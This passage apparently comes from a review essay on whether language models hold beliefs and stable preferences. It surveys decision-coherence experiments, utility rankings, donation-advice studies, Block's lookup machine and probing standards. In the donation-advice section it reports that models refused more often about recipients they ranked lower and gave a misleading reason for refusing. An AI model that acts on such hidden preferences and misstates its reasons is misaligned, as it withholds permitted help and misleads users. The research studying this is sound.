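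Some evidence suggests that one belief does explain many decisions. In the decision that came without a rule, stronger models came closer to switching at a single level of belief. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same four medical problems and four models. They inferred which penalties for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain each model's decisions, given its stated probabilities. When the models had no instructions about penalties, between 61% and 82% of their decisions matched those implied by the inferred penalties. The penalties that the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 60%. When the researchers told the models which penalties to use, the models usually moved in the right direction, but often not far enough or too far. Models that merely followed instructions would not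 behave this way. In some settings, however, the models deferred on almost every patient, and it is easy to find penalties that explain an agent that always does the same thing.

Applying a decision rule also appears to be a separate skill from keeping a belief steady. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on cases from 20 datasets. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. With the same evidence, their probabilities also shifted when the researchers mentioned costs or payoffs. The researchers then trained each model to keep its original probability and choose the action that followed from it.

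The training reduced both faults, but the two improvements carried over to new problems differently. Models applied the rule almost as well to subjects they hadn't met in training, but less well to unfamiliar descriptions of the payoffs. When training left out a whole class of similar descriptions, models trained to answer without reasoning still got 16% to 43% of decisions wrong. The models' probabilities, in contrast, stayed steady under new descriptions but less so with new subjects. A weak model's contradictory decisions may therefore come from misapplying the rule rather than from lacking a belief. A strong model's consistency, likewise, partly reflects its skill with decision rules.

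The evidence hardest to reconcile with one belief explaining many decisions comes from a test in which models could decline to answer questions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a correct answer and nothing for declining, with a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. If a model's confidence in its answer is c, answering gains c − (1 − c)λ points on average, so it should answer only when c is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% for a penalty of 10 points. The models almost never declined, however high the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

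One of them was DeepSeek V3.2, which Smolin and Wilder also tested. Its average stated confidence was 85% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult question set. When the penalty was 10 or more, only 18% of its choices matched what its confidence implied. Wang and colleagues found that every model would have scored better if an outside program had applied the rule to the model's stated confidence. Even with the rule applied, every model would have lost fewer points by declining every question, so the stated confidences were a poor guide.

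The two sets of results are compatible because the tests used different thresholds and asked about different things. All of Smolin and Wilder's thresholds were 33.3% or lower, so they never checked whether a model holds back when it needs to be 91% sure. Their questions were also about patients, players and experiments, whereas Wang and colleagues asked models about the reliability of their own answers. A model may have a real opinion about its answer but give more weight to answering than to avoiding lost points. Or it may just tend to say something like "85%" after answering. A test that used the same high thresholds for questions about patients would help to separate these possibilities.

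### Beyond single yes-or-no questions

Smolin and Wilder's method applies to questions with two possible answers. A programming agent looking for a bug may have to divide its confidence among dozens of files, and no single number can represent that. The nine models are also a small sample, and even GPT-5.6 Terra is older than GPT-6.1 Sol, which Potash tested on probabilities. The researchers kept only cases in which all 16 of a model's answers were readable, which removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases. Wilder is an author of four of the studies described here, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat them.

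Each decision also stood alone, whereas an agent acts repeatedly in situations that its earlier actions have changed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports an early attempt to study this. The researchers recorded 3,194 moves by the model gpt-oss-20b in 200 attempts at the grid with the key and the door. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. With these estimates, they could calculate how much value it gave up, judged by its own beliefs and values, when it didn't make the best move.

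When the model reasoned before moving, this loss fell from 0.47 to 0.27. Its moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs became vaguer. The researchers could identify the model's exact square from its internal activity 35% of the time before the reasoning and 13% afterwards. So reasoning seems to have helped the model use what it knew rather than locate itself more precisely. But the values the researchers inferred predicted only 29% of its moves without reasoning and 45% with it, when guessing among the four directions would get 25% right. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from the researchers misjudging what the model was trying to do.

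## Whether language models have stable preferences

The researchers who studied gpt-oss-20b on its grid had to infer from its moves how much it valued each square. Other researchers ask models directly which of two outcomes they would prefer, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and check whether the answers fit a single ranking. Strong models' answers mostly fit one, but there is much less evidence that these rankings affect the models' other behaviour.

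### A ranking built from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for indifference. The researchers generally asked each question ten times, tried the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

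They then fitted a random-utility model, which allows for some inconsistency by giving each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Equal averages give 50%. Suppose every variance is 0.5, so that the square root is 1, and a model chooses a horse over a kayak 84% of the time and a flat in New York over the horse 84% of the time. Averages of 0 for the kayak, 1 for the horse and 2 for the flat fit both results, and they predict that the model will choose the flat over the kayak about 98% of the time. If it usually chose the kayak instead, its preferences would go in a circle, and no set of averages would fit.

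With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 possible pairs, but the fit uses only 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome. A close fit therefore means that some of a model's choices predict others, so the choices form a real pattern by Dennett's test.

The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. Circular preferences, which violate the axiom of transitivity, became rarer. In the largest models, they appeared in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes, compared with the 25% that tossing a coin for each choice would produce. More capable models also came closer to valuing lotteries as an expected-utility maximiser would. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

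The main result holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies, or rescues of various numbers of people or animals, grouped by religion, nationality or species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. Some of the rescue choices were easy to predict, since a model that prefers saving 1,000 people to saving one will often choose the larger group whatever its religion. The policies involved no such numbers, and the average for them was 92.1%, the lowest of the four subjects but still high.

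### What a good fit leaves out

A program that always chose whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would fit a utility function perfectly, like Shah's agent that favours actions starting with "A". But if it chose a horse over a kayak, nobody would say that it wanted the horse more. Language models do more than sort words, but they have read a great deal about what people think of asteroid strikes and free flats, and they could produce a sensible ranking just by reporting which outcome people generally consider better.

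Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the rankings carried over to open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is better evidence than more answers of "A" or "B", but the models are still answering questions about hypothetical choices.

Forced choices also don't distinguish having no preference from being unable to compare. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labelled "A". It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, regardless of the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues infer that models express indifference by always picking "A" when they have no other way to do so. In support, they found that counting such answers as 50–50 made the utilities fit better across a wide range of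 models.

That seems right but incomplete. Instead of being indifferent, GPT-4o may have a preferential gap, like the assistant that couldn't rank the mountains against the sea. Averaging over the two orders gives 50% in either case. Raising the sum slightly, to $3,500 for instance, would help distinguish them, because an indifferent model should then take the money.

The most widely reported results from *Utility Engineering* were its "exchange rates". GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers obtained such figures by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

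U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The number a measures how much weight the model gives to the number of people saved, and b measures how much it favours the country. Suppose a is the same for two countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. With the variances from the earlier example, the model would choose the Japanese group over an American group of the same size 68% of the time. The exchange rate is e^(0.46/a). If a is 1, the model values one Japanese life as much as about 1.6 American lives. If a is 0.2, the rate is 10 to 1, although the model would still choose the Japanese group over an equal American group 68% of the time. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one nationality, or that it favours it slightly and gives little weight to the number of people saved.

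### Answers that shift with the format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that many of the preferences researchers find in language models result from how the researchers ask. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often changed the replies by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

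Khan and colleagues then retested how GPT-4o values lives in different countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. It chose "No preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included that option. Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's answers are largely constructed in response to how it is asked.

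*Utility Engineering* reports that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when the questions were translated into six other languages, reworded, given typing errors or relabelled options, or placed after long passages of software engineering. But every version still forced a choice, so these checks don't address the result with the neutral option.

That result also does not show that GPT-4o is indifferent. If it were, its forced answers should split evenly once the order of the options is balanced, but they consistently favoured certain countries. Mazeika and colleagues had already pointed out that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found something similar in tests of social bias. When models could decline to answer, the answers they did give closely matched their forced choices, so a high rate of declining was not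 evidence that a model was unbiased.

On the other hand, a parent who says they love both children equally might name one if pressed, and we wouldn't conclude that the forced answer was the honest one. GPT-4o may likewise have a slight preference that it doesn't act on when it can choose a neutral option. Researchers could test how much the preference matters by offering unequal numbers of lives and keeping the neutral option. When a model is asked to choose between saving ten people in Japan and twelve in the United States, we should expect it to save the ten if it values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, and the twelve if its preference only breaks ties.

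A model's preferences seem to change more with its deployment context than with typography. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that deployment context shifts a model's ranking of countries. Personas can also change a model's preferences, although *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identified a single pattern of internal activity that tracks a model's choices between tasks even as the prompt changes those choices. If this is right, different preferences may share some internal mechanisms, but an observer would still need to know the context to predict the model's choice.

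### Advice about donations

Two studies from 2026 looked for effects of these preferences outside the questions used to measure them. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models, which they did not name. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and turned the choices into scores with the Elo system used to rate chess players. They also separately asked for a direct ranking of 36 of the recipients. They then looked at what the models did when a user wanted help. The table gives rank correlations with the Elo scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

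| What the model did | Relationship to its preferences |
|---|---|
| Ranked 36 recipients directly | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advised a user which of two recipients to give to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advised a user how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refused to give advice about less-preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answered reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, slightly less in one, no clear effect in two |
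| Carried out longer tasks to win money for a recipient | No effect found |

An updated abstract, which the institute published in August 2026, describes simulated users whose priorities either matched or conflicted with the model's preferences. Slama and colleagues still report that all five models gave advice in line with their own preferences, although nobody told the models to act on them.

The very high correlations for advice about pairs are weaker evidence of consistency across tasks than they seem, because "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and the models answered both by picking one of two names. Their advice matched their pairwise choices more closely than their direct rankings did. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own opinions. Dividing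 $100,000 differs more from choosing between two names, so a correlation of at least 0.80 on that task is better evidence of consistency.

More surprisingly, all five models refused more often when a question involved recipients they liked less. The researchers measured this by repeating each question until the model answered, up to 100 times, and counting the attempts. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing. They almost always said that giving was a personal decision when they refused to discuss their favourites, but they gave that reason in only 51% to 61% of refusals about the recipients they liked least. A user who received one of these refusals could not tell that the model's preferences had made it more likely.

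Even so, refusing is an odd way to promote a cause, because it sends no money to anyone. A model that wanted to help its preferred recipients would have more reason to answer, at least when one of them was among the options. Some recipients may simply be controversial, which could both lower their ranking and make a model less likely to discuss them.

### Working for a favoured cause

People usually put more effort into something when they care about the result. Slama and colleagues tested whether models do the same. They told each model that it was helping a user in a competition, and that correct answers would earn money for one of the 72 recipients. The questions came from BoolQ, a test in which the model reads a passage and answers yes or no. Two models did better for recipients they preferred. In one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred to 89.5% for the most preferred,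 or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

The longer tasks came from GAIA, which requires searching for information and using tools, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Each model attempted 53 GAIA tasks and 16 Cybench tasks, repeating each task five times for every one of its five favourite and five least favourite recipients. The researchers found no significant difference in performance between the two groups of recipients, but they warn that their test could have missed a small one. A rough calculation supports this warning. With 1,325 GAIA attempts and 400 Cybench attempts per group, a model that succeeded about half the time could easily show a gap of four percentage points on GAIA or seven on Cybench by chance. The test would not have detected an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

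Zhou and Ackerman ran a larger test of the same idea with their seven models. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's work was chosen as the best. That outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of three other models then compared work done for a top-third outcome with work done for a bottom-third one, without knowing which was which. If the models had cared about the outcomes, the work done for the preferred ones should have won more often.

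It won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't reliably help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better essays than a competition with nothing at stake.

A result like this could mean that the models were already doing their best, or that the judges couldn't recognise better work. Zhou and Ackerman ruled out both by changing other parts of the prompt. When they urged a model to try hard, its work beat the ordinary version 76.8% of the time, though the judges may partly have been rewarding length, since urging made the failure reports about 66 words longer on average. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a rate of 61.2%. The models did respond to some consequences. When success would fund a plainly harmful cause, their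 work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no stated consequence. The researchers had picked these causes because developers were likely to have trained models to avoid them, so the drop in quality may come from that training and not from the models' rankings.

### A goal, a habit of advising, or a way of answering

A model may rank one charity above another and recommend it to users, yet work no harder for it than for the other. This behaviour can be described in at least three ways. The model may want the charity to do well. It may be disposed to favour the charity only when giving advice. Or it may have learned to associate the charity's name with words like "effective" and "trusted", and so rank it first whenever a question calls for a comparison.

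The case for a goal is the weakest. A goal should connect different kinds of action, as Sydney's desire for beer does, but in these studies the preferences that models express mostly don't affect what they do in other tasks. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may overwhelm a real preference. This is plausible, since a translator with a favourite charity might still translate everyone's letters equally well out of professional pride. But this would explain her consistency only if she worked near her limit every time. Zhou and Ackerman's models did better when urged, which shows they had plenty of room to improve, yet they didn't do so for the outcomes they ranked highest.

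So if the preferences are goals, they are too weak for their effect on how well a model works to be detected among the other influences. Stronger ones may exist in other models or situations. Slama and colleagues kept their models' reasoning to a minimum, and Zhou and Ackerman couldn't afford to test the most capable models.

A disposition limited to advice fits the results better. It predicts both which of two recipients a model will name and how it will divide a large sum, which would be useful to a charity deciding whether to worry about chatbots. The advice can also affect where real money goes, whether or not the model wants anything. Slama and colleagues lean towards the third description and think their results probably reflect associations learned from training data.

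The second and third descriptions are hard to tell apart because the researchers always asked the models for an opinion. Suppose instead that an agent was managing a user's accounts, with instructions to give any money left at the end of the year to any registered charity. If it regularly chose the charity it had ranked highest, even when another came first in the directory and was easier to pay, it would be acting on the preference without having been asked to compare charities. If it took the first name in the directory, the ranking would look much more like a way of answering questions.

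### Stable enough for goals?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that, for an interpretationist, whether a model has goals depends on whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They do not see a chatbot's restriction to text as much of an obstacle, because a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires, and some models can now control robots.

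Goldstein and Levinstein draw some of their evidence from games. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. In a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, an early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had previously played the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but it asked for less as a responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can use game theory to deal with other agents.

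The same behaviour could also count against stable goals. Playing the responder may teach a model which offers are likely to be rejected, so that it offers more in order to make money. But it may only make the model more generous, which would mean its aim has shifted with the context. To distinguish these explanations, one could tell the model in advance exactly which offers the responder will accept. Experience as the responder would then teach it nothing useful, so a model that wanted money should offer the lowest acceptable amount whichever role it had played before.

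*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated preferences with their choices in games. The researchers estimated each model's preferences from its answers to questions, then used them to predict its choices in the last round of several games, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with. An observer relying on the model's answers would have misjudged how it balanced its own gain against other considerations.

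Coding agents provide stronger evidence of goals. They break a large task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. We would expect something with a goal to change its means while keeping its end, and a list of trigger words would have trouble reproducing this behaviour. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the goal comes from the user's prompt, that most agents start each session with no memory of the last, and that their behaviour may come from a mix of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. The first point should worry them less than it does, because an employee who is told to fix a bug can come to want it fixed, and we usually regard that desire as the employee's own.

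Instability has been regarded as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Lederman offer a possible reply by treating each conversation as a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing poetry has no interest in chess. This helps with coding agents, but it doesn't help much with GPT-4o's opinions about countries, where changing the answer scale alone changed the result. Treating every question as a new agent would be like treating an assistant that answers randomly about rain as 300 separate believers.

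Their other suggested reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which explains its changing answers, and that it sometimes lies in pursuit of that goal. A model that wanted to please might say "No preference" about human lives when it could, pick a country when it had to, and do equally good work for every charity. But almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone. Zhou and Ackerman's results also count somewhat against the idea. Their prompts already said that the model was in a competition and that the best entry would win, so a model eager to please should have done its best without further urging. Perhaps the urging told it how much effort was wanted. If so, it should respond just as well to a calm statement that the user would like the most careful work possible.

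Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of models in games suggestive and the competence of coding agents hard to dismiss, but they don't think the evidence settles whether models have goals. They recommend testing whether a model's strategy in a game survives changes to the prompt. Results on fixed rankings are not encouraging. Slama and colleagues report that Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) found no unified set of preferences in most of the models they tested when the choices involved trade-offs specific to AI. The clearest goals that models show are still the ones their users give them, such as getting a program to run, and those usually last no longer than the task.

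## Whether coherent behaviour is enough

No language model has yet been coherent in every way that researchers have measured. If a future model's probabilities added up, its bets and advice followed from them, and it worked hardest for the outcomes it ranked highest, an interpretationist would say that it had beliefs and goals. Many philosophers would first want to know how it produced its answers, because of a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*.

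### A machine that looks up its replies

Block imagines a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The number of such conversations is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour and English has a finite number of words. A team of programmers writes them all down, keeping the replies in character by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. In a tidier version, the conversations form a branching tree with one reply from the machine at each point.

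If the programmers did their job well, the tree version would be as consistent as the steady rain assistant. Given the same weather data, it would put the chance of rain at 70%, offer 70 cents for the ticket and recommend the umbrella, because Aunt Bertha would, and this would hold even in conversations that nobody had ever had with it. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because it only looks up replies that were recorded in advance.

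His target was a definition of intelligence, in the sense of being able to think at all, as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. A parallel argument applies to belief:

1. If coherent behaviour were enough for having beliefs, anything that behaved as coherently as a believer, in actual and possible situations, would have beliefs.
2. A lookup machine could behave that coherently.
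3. A lookup machine has no beliefs.
4. So coherent behaviour is not enough, and whether a system has beliefs depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

The first premise only defines "enough". The claim that a lookup machine could be this coherent depends on the number of possible typed conversations being finite. Block thinks programmers could in principle write a lookup table for a whole robot too, because eyes that recorded the world as grids of black and white dots could receive only a finite number of picture sequences in an hour.

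Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" describes a machine that converses by looking up replies its programmers stored in advance. Block argues that the machine doesn't think, because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that very conversation. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is any good at chess. Block's conclusion rules out only this way of producing behaviour, so Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent.

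One reply to Block is that a machine that looks up whole conversations could not exist. On a rough estimate he discusses, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine need only be conceivable, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is. His answer works equally well against interpretationists, who make a similar claim about belief, but not against someone who treats coherence only as evidence of belief. Real computers can store only a tiny fraction of those conversations, so one that keeps answering new questions coherently must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

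Another reply is that the machine would eventually fail the test, because it has nothing left to say after an hour, whereas a person could go on. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. His critic can say that people stop because they tire or die, not because they lose the ability to understand sentences. But the critic is then separating one mental mechanism from others that interfere with it, and so already concedes that internal processes matter. Critics make the same concession if they define intelligence as replying sensibly without searching through a rapidly growing number of possibilities.

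*Behaviorism and psychologism* attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. This is right for any table that someone could build, because such a table would be incomplete and would fail when someone asked about anything it left out, much as the robustness strategy exposes a student who has memorised the answers. A complete table has no such gaps within the hour it covers.

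Interpretationists can also say that the machine does have beliefs. Objective interpretationism seems to imply this if the beliefs belong to the best theory of what the machine does. A less startling answer is that the beliefs behind its replies are the programmers'. The machine recommends the umbrella because a programmer worked out what Aunt Bertha would think about the rain. But this answer depends on where the replies came from, not only on the machine's behaviour. It also doesn't cover a recording that came into existence by chance, which Block considers logically possible.

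Most obviously, the machine lacks a single state underlying its separate answers. When a person stops expecting rain, all three answers change. But if someone changed the machine's stored forecast from 70% to 10%, it would still offer 70 cents for the ticket in another conversation, because that reply is stored separately.

This may also explain why another of Block's examples is less convincing. He thinks a computer wouldn't be intelligent if it imitated you by calculating the path of every particle in your body. But the calculation would include whatever in your brain makes you expect rain, and altering that part would change the simulated forecast, bet and advice together.

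### Playing the part of a believer

Language models may be more like actors than believers, even though they are not lookup tables. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing whatever character its instructions and the conversation so far suggest. They are writing mainly about models that have only been pre-trained. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might say that France are the champions. A person who said this would be sincerely mistaken, but on this account the model is playing a knowledgeable person speaking in 2018. Shanahan and colleagues call this "role-play all the way down", meaning that the model itself has no beliefs or goals.

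Shanahan and colleagues' best evidence comes from the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that agrees to do the same may not choose an object, and may simply give answers that fit its earlier ones. The user can check by asking it to reveal the object and then regenerating that reply. If it names a teapot once and a kettle the next time, it had never settled on either, even though its answers during the game were consistent. The researchers think a chatbot's character is similar, with the model keeping many possible characters open and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on.

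One reply is that a portrayal that guides action explains the same things a belief does. A programming agent playing an assistant who thinks a file is in another folder will open that folder, and will look elsewhere if the file isn't there. To predict its next command, an observer needs to know what the character thinks, whether or not anything else in the system thinks it. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say that once role play affects the world, through users or tools such as email, the difference between really acting for oneself and playing someone who does "starts to look a little moot".

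The term "role play" also loses much of its usual meaning here. An actor playing a fearless king will run if the theatre catches fire, because the actor's own beliefs and desires differ from the king's. If a model has no beliefs of its own, it has none to act on when the role play is interrupted. It can switch to another character, but that is also a role.

Researchers can test the remaining objection, that the model never commits itself. They could regenerate an assistant's forecast many times from the same point in a conversation and check whether it stays near 70%. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could easily fix its problem with twenty questions by writing the object down in hidden notes. Models that reason before answering can do this, and Smolin and Wilder found that these models' later answers partly depend on which reasoning they happened to write. So a model may commit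 itself partway through a conversation, even if it had no settled view at the start.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, go further and argue that the characters themselves have minds. They compare chatbots to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a subservient bard. The queen snaps at the bard whenever he speaks out of turn, though Roberta may have nothing against Callum. To follow the game, we have to ascribe attitudes to the queen that Roberta doesn't have. They argue that predicting a conversation with a chatbot likewise requires ascribing beliefs to the character that the user and the model create together. By Dennett's test, this makes the character a real pattern. They don't claim that it is conscious.

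Keeling and Street are replying to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who regards a lasting character as an illusion because a different computer may process each step of a conversation. Birch imagines a clinic where patients see a new doctor at every visit, and each doctor passes on a full transcript to the next. Nobody would say the patient had been seeing one doctor all along. Keeling and Street answer that two running copies of a model are much more alike than two doctors. If the new doctor were an exact functional duplicate of the old one, with the same memories and dispositions, the transcript would no longer be the only link between them.

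Keeling and Street's view needs some limit, or it would imply that the volleyball Tom Hanks's character befriends in *Cast Away* has a mind. They therefore require the model to sustain its own part in the shared story. This excludes the volleyball, because its owner imagines everything it says, but not the lookup machine, which would sustain its part perfectly for an hour.

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) is more cautious. It advises against taking talk of belief too seriously for simple chatbots, because they can't take a full part in the human practice of checking and correcting claims. But it allows that role play differs little from the real thing in some narrow contexts, and that longer lives and lasting memories could narrow the gap between role-played and real needs and desires.

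### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Some philosophers think that a belief must be an identifiable state inside the system that carries information and helps cause what the system does. This requirement would exclude the lookup machine and give the word "belief" something definite to refer to. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) gives a more practical reason for looking inside. Researchers can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive money and may not want any. However, researchers can inspect and alter every number in the model, which nobody can do with a brain.

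The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that receives some of a model's internal activity but not the sentence that caused it. Researchers train the probe to tell from this activity whether the sentence is true. If it succeeds, the model may be representing truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether such a representation is close enough to a belief:

| Standard | What it requires | Example |
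|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true |
| Coherence | It treats related sentences consistently | It gives the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject | A probe that works for the locations of cities also works for the sizes of numbers |
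| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | Making the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false changes its advice for a wet day |

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy is one of the standards because true beliefs should help to explain why a model does well. It has the same role as Davidson's principle of charity and, like that principle, applies only to fairly obvious matters, so nobody could test a probe with a claim such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct".

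No single standard is enough. An earlier team had trained probes for accuracy and got impressive results, but the sentences it used contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were evidently detecting something other than truth. Unlike accuracy, coherence is something researchers can test without knowing the answers. They know, for example, that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even, without knowing which. But a model that represented what most Westerners believe might be nearly as coherent as one that represented what is true.

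Models may only partly meet the uniformity requirement. Other researchers found that models represent truth somewhat differently in positive and negative statements, even when both are about cities. The use requirement is the hardest to test, because nobody fully understands how a model turns its internal states into text. True beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to inform people or deceive them.

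The first three standards concern what researchers can read from inside the model, while the use standard connects this to behaviour. Together they could clarify the case of the divided rain assistant, which forecasts a 70% chance of rain, pays only 40 cents for a bet on rain and doesn't advise its user to take an umbrella. If a probe found the same 70% during all three tasks, and altering it changed the forecast, the price and the advice, it would make sense to ascribe one belief and attribute the inconsistency to the assistant's rules for betting and advising. Three different figures, each guiding one task, would support ascribing three beliefs. The lookup machine would fail the use standard because it has no state that represents rain and guides more than one answer.

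Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding a concept inside a model is not enough to identify a belief. If the concept of an earthquake is active, the model may believe that one has happened, want one to happen, or be supposing one for the sake of argument. He wants researchers to build a "thought log" that records a system's important beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time.

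### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can tell a belief from similar states. Their main example is acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A wedding planner may accept that it will rain and order a marquee while thinking that it probably won't. An AI assistant that accepted rain in this way might have a state that was accurate on wet days, fitted its other states and guided its plans. That state could therefore meet all four standards without being a belief.

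An observer has to change the circumstances to distinguish believing something from only acting as if it were true. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change. A wedding planner might act as if it will rain only because rain would ruin the wedding. If the event became a picnic for two, the planner would stop acting that way, even with the same forecast. Friedman and Duede make a similar point about fragmented beliefs.

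They support this with examples from neuroscience. Nobody who studied a single ostrich feather would discover flight. Some fish find their way in the dark by producing weak electric fields. Researchers studied how these fish respond by applying signals to the whole fish. They had to watch the fish hunt to learn that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

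Similarly, researchers looking for a language model's representation of an Othello board got very different results depending on whether they labelled the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

Friedman and Duede think research on models' internals is worthwhile but not the largest part of the inquiry. They would vary a model's training, prompts, tools and memory of the conversation, and observe how its behaviour changes. Herrmann and Levinstein give more weight to internals, partly because they regard models' behaviour as very limited, with no long-term planning and almost no output except text. That description fits current agents poorly, which plan, run programs and send emails, so the case for relying mainly on probes of internals has weakened.

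The two sides are closer than the title of the newer paper suggests, because the standard of use already refers to behaviour. An experimenter could alter a suspected belief about rain and check whether the forecast, the price and the advice all change, first with a dollar at stake and then with a thousand. This would test whether the three share a cause, which they do not in the lookup machine, and whether the result depends on the stakes, as acceptance does.

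### Quasi-beliefs and as-if beliefs

On Chalmers's definition, a system quasi-believes that it will rain if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it will rain. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new word, so someone who thinks belief needs the right internal structure can accept his definition too. The lookup machine would have quasi-beliefs, and people could still disagree about whether it had beliefs.

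Chalmers argues that a core of consistency is enough for a language model to have quasi-beliefs, against the objection that models are too unstable even for that. A model can have many quasi-beliefs and still lack them in areas where its answers conflict. This fits the evidence fairly well, since strong models' medical judgements were much more consistent than GPT-4o's opinions about countries. But a model that is consistent in one area may not be consistent in others.

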